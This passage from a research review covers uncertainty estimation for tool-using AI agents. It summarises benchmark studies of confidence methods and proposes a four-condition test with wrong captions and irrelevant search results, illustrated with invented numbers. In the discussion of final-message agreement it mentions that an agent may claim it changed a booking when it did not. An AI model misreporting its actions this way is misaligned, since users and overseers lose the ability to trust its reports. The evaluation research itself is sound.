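The comparison must also use only information available when the estimate is made. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the number of steps was a better uncertainty signal on average than token probabilities on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which are both text-only. But the total number of steps is unknown until a run ends, so estimates made during the run can't use it. When Lin and colleagues gave their simple model this total, its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.562 to 0.645.

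For Chameleon, a tester could record confidence after the caption, the search and the solution. Because the plan is fixed before the run, the tester would learn little from the step number about how the run is going. A better simple baseline would use the planned modules and whether the question has an image, because Chameleon is less accurate on image questions. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) plans similar tests of tool-using agents, measuring AUROC, ECE and the accuracy of early warnings as more of the run becomes visible.

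### Do single-answer methods work for agents?

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether confidence methods designed for single answers can predict if an agent will complete a task. They ran five models on four text-only sets of tasks. One set had 200 tasks that involved calling software functions, and the other three had 278 customer-service tasks in total, for shops, airlines and telecom companies. For methods that compare repeated runs, they ran each task three more times.

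The table gives the AUROC of each method's best variant, averaged over the combinations of model and task set.

| What the confidence is based on | Variants | Extra runs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 2 | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the final messages of repeated runs | 1 | 3 | 0.603 |
| Agreement between the actions in repeated runs | 4 | 3 | 0.705 |
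| Another model's judgment of whether repeated runs had the same outcome | 1 | 3 | 0.686 |

The methods only partly carried over to agents. Comparing final messages is the closest match to ordinary self-consistency, and it had the lowest average. An agent may report in its last message that it changed a booking when it didn't, so agreement between messages is weak evidence that the task was done. Comparing the agents' actions worked better.

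Token probabilities did poorly even though their 12 variants gave them the most chances to produce a high score in the table. The best variant differed between models and tasks, so a user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging the probabilities of its actions over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228.

The model's assessment of its own run was the best option that needed little compute, but it was unreliable. One form of it, the P(True) self-check, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the function-calling tasks and 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Comparing outcomes failed in one case where the agent completed only 11% of its tasks. Most of the comparisons in that case were between two failed runs, and AUROC fell to 0.342.

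Bouchard and Chauhan also tried formulas modeled on SAUP, which gives more weight to steps that go off course. On the customer-service tasks, the best formula had an average AUROC of 0.434, below both chance and the best simple rule (0.53). This isn't a fair test of SAUP itself, because the recorded runs lacked the separate thoughts it uses and the labels needed to train its weights.

Many of the differences are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks and some agents rarely succeeded or rarely failed. The study shows that a method needs a fresh test on each kind of task. It left out uncertainty about what the tools return and didn't test web browsing, so it doesn't show how any of these methods would respond to a wrong caption.

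### A four-condition test

A direct way to find out is to give a pipeline the same questions with good and bad evidence. Huang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled rationales is the closest precedent, but it changed only one kind of evidence. A fuller test would use four conditions:

- an accurate caption and relevant search results
- a wrong caption and relevant search results
- an accurate caption and irrelevant search results
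- a wrong caption and irrelevant search results

The test should use questions that the model can't answer without the evidence. An experimenter can find these by asking each question several times without a caption or search results, and with the options in different orders. People should then check that each accurate caption contains the information needed to answer the question.

The bad evidence should be hard to dismiss. ScienceQA sorts its questions into 379 skills, so a wrong caption could come from another question that tests the same skill. For example, a picture of a jump rope could be given a caption about scissors. Irrelevant search results could likewise come from a related question. Both should be about as long as the good evidence they replace, since extra text can raise confidence by itself.

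For each condition, the experimenter records accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC. If the experimenter rescales the confidence estimates, they have to fit the rescaling on other questions and apply it equally to all four conditions, because a real pipeline isn't told when its caption is wrong.

The invented numbers below show how the results could distinguish a confidence estimate that responds to evidence from one that is merely cautious. The example uses 200 questions, and the pipeline's accuracy in each condition is the same for both estimates.

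The cautious estimate comes from a pipeline that gave 95% confidence to the 100 questions that looked easy and 75% to the 100 that looked hard, regardless of the evidence. Someone then subtracted 15 points from every confidence, leaving 80% and 60%. The table's four conditions run from clean evidence to both kinds of bad evidence. In that order, the pipeline gets 95%, 90%, 75% and 60% of the easy-looking questions right, and 85%, 70%, 45% and 40% of the hard-looking ones.

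The responsive estimate gives each answer a confidence of either 95% or 45%, and in every condition both numbers match the actual accuracy of the answers that receive them. It gives 95% to nine answers in ten when the evidence is clean, but to only one in ten when the caption and the search results are both bad.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Cautious: confidence | Cautious: ECE | Cautious: AUROC | Responsive: confidence | Responsive: ECE | Responsive: AUROC |
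|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.64 | 90% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant search results | 80% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.66 | 80% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Wrong caption | 60% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.66 | 60% | 0 | 0.72 |
| Both | 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% | 0 | 0.59 |
| **All conditions pooled** | **70%** | **70%** | **0** | **0.62** | **70%** | **0** | **0.80** |

Pooled expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish the two, because it is zero for both. Subtracting 15 points lowered the cautious estimate's pooled ECE from 0.15 to zero, which would look like a major improvement in a published table, but it raised the estimate's ECE on clean evidence from 0.05 to 0.20.

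Average confidence distinguishes the two estimates most clearly. The responsive estimate falls from 90% to 50% as the evidence gets worse, in line with accuracy, while the cautious one stays at 70%. Pooled AUROC also distinguishes them, at 0.80 for the responsive estimate and 0.62 for the cautious one. AUROC within a single condition may not, since the two values are almost equal when both kinds of evidence are bad.

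The cautious estimate is also calibrated only for this mix of conditions. Suppose 85% of a real pipeline's questions have clean evidence and each of the other conditions accounts for 5%. Accuracy would then be 86%, the cautious estimate's ECE would be 0.16, and the responsive estimate's ECE would still be zero.

No estimate could do this well on undetectable errors. If a wrong caption fits the question and nothing else in the pipeline's input contradicts it, the best possible confidence is the average accuracy over all the cases that look the same. The experimenter should report detectable and undetectable errors separately. In the jump-rope question, for example, turning off the text detector would make the scissors caption error undetectable by removing the clue that exposes it.

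Two hundred questions would be too few for a real test. With clean evidence, the pipeline gets only 20 of them wrong, so the AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.06. The four versions of a question aren't independent, so standard errors should be computed by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's four versions together.
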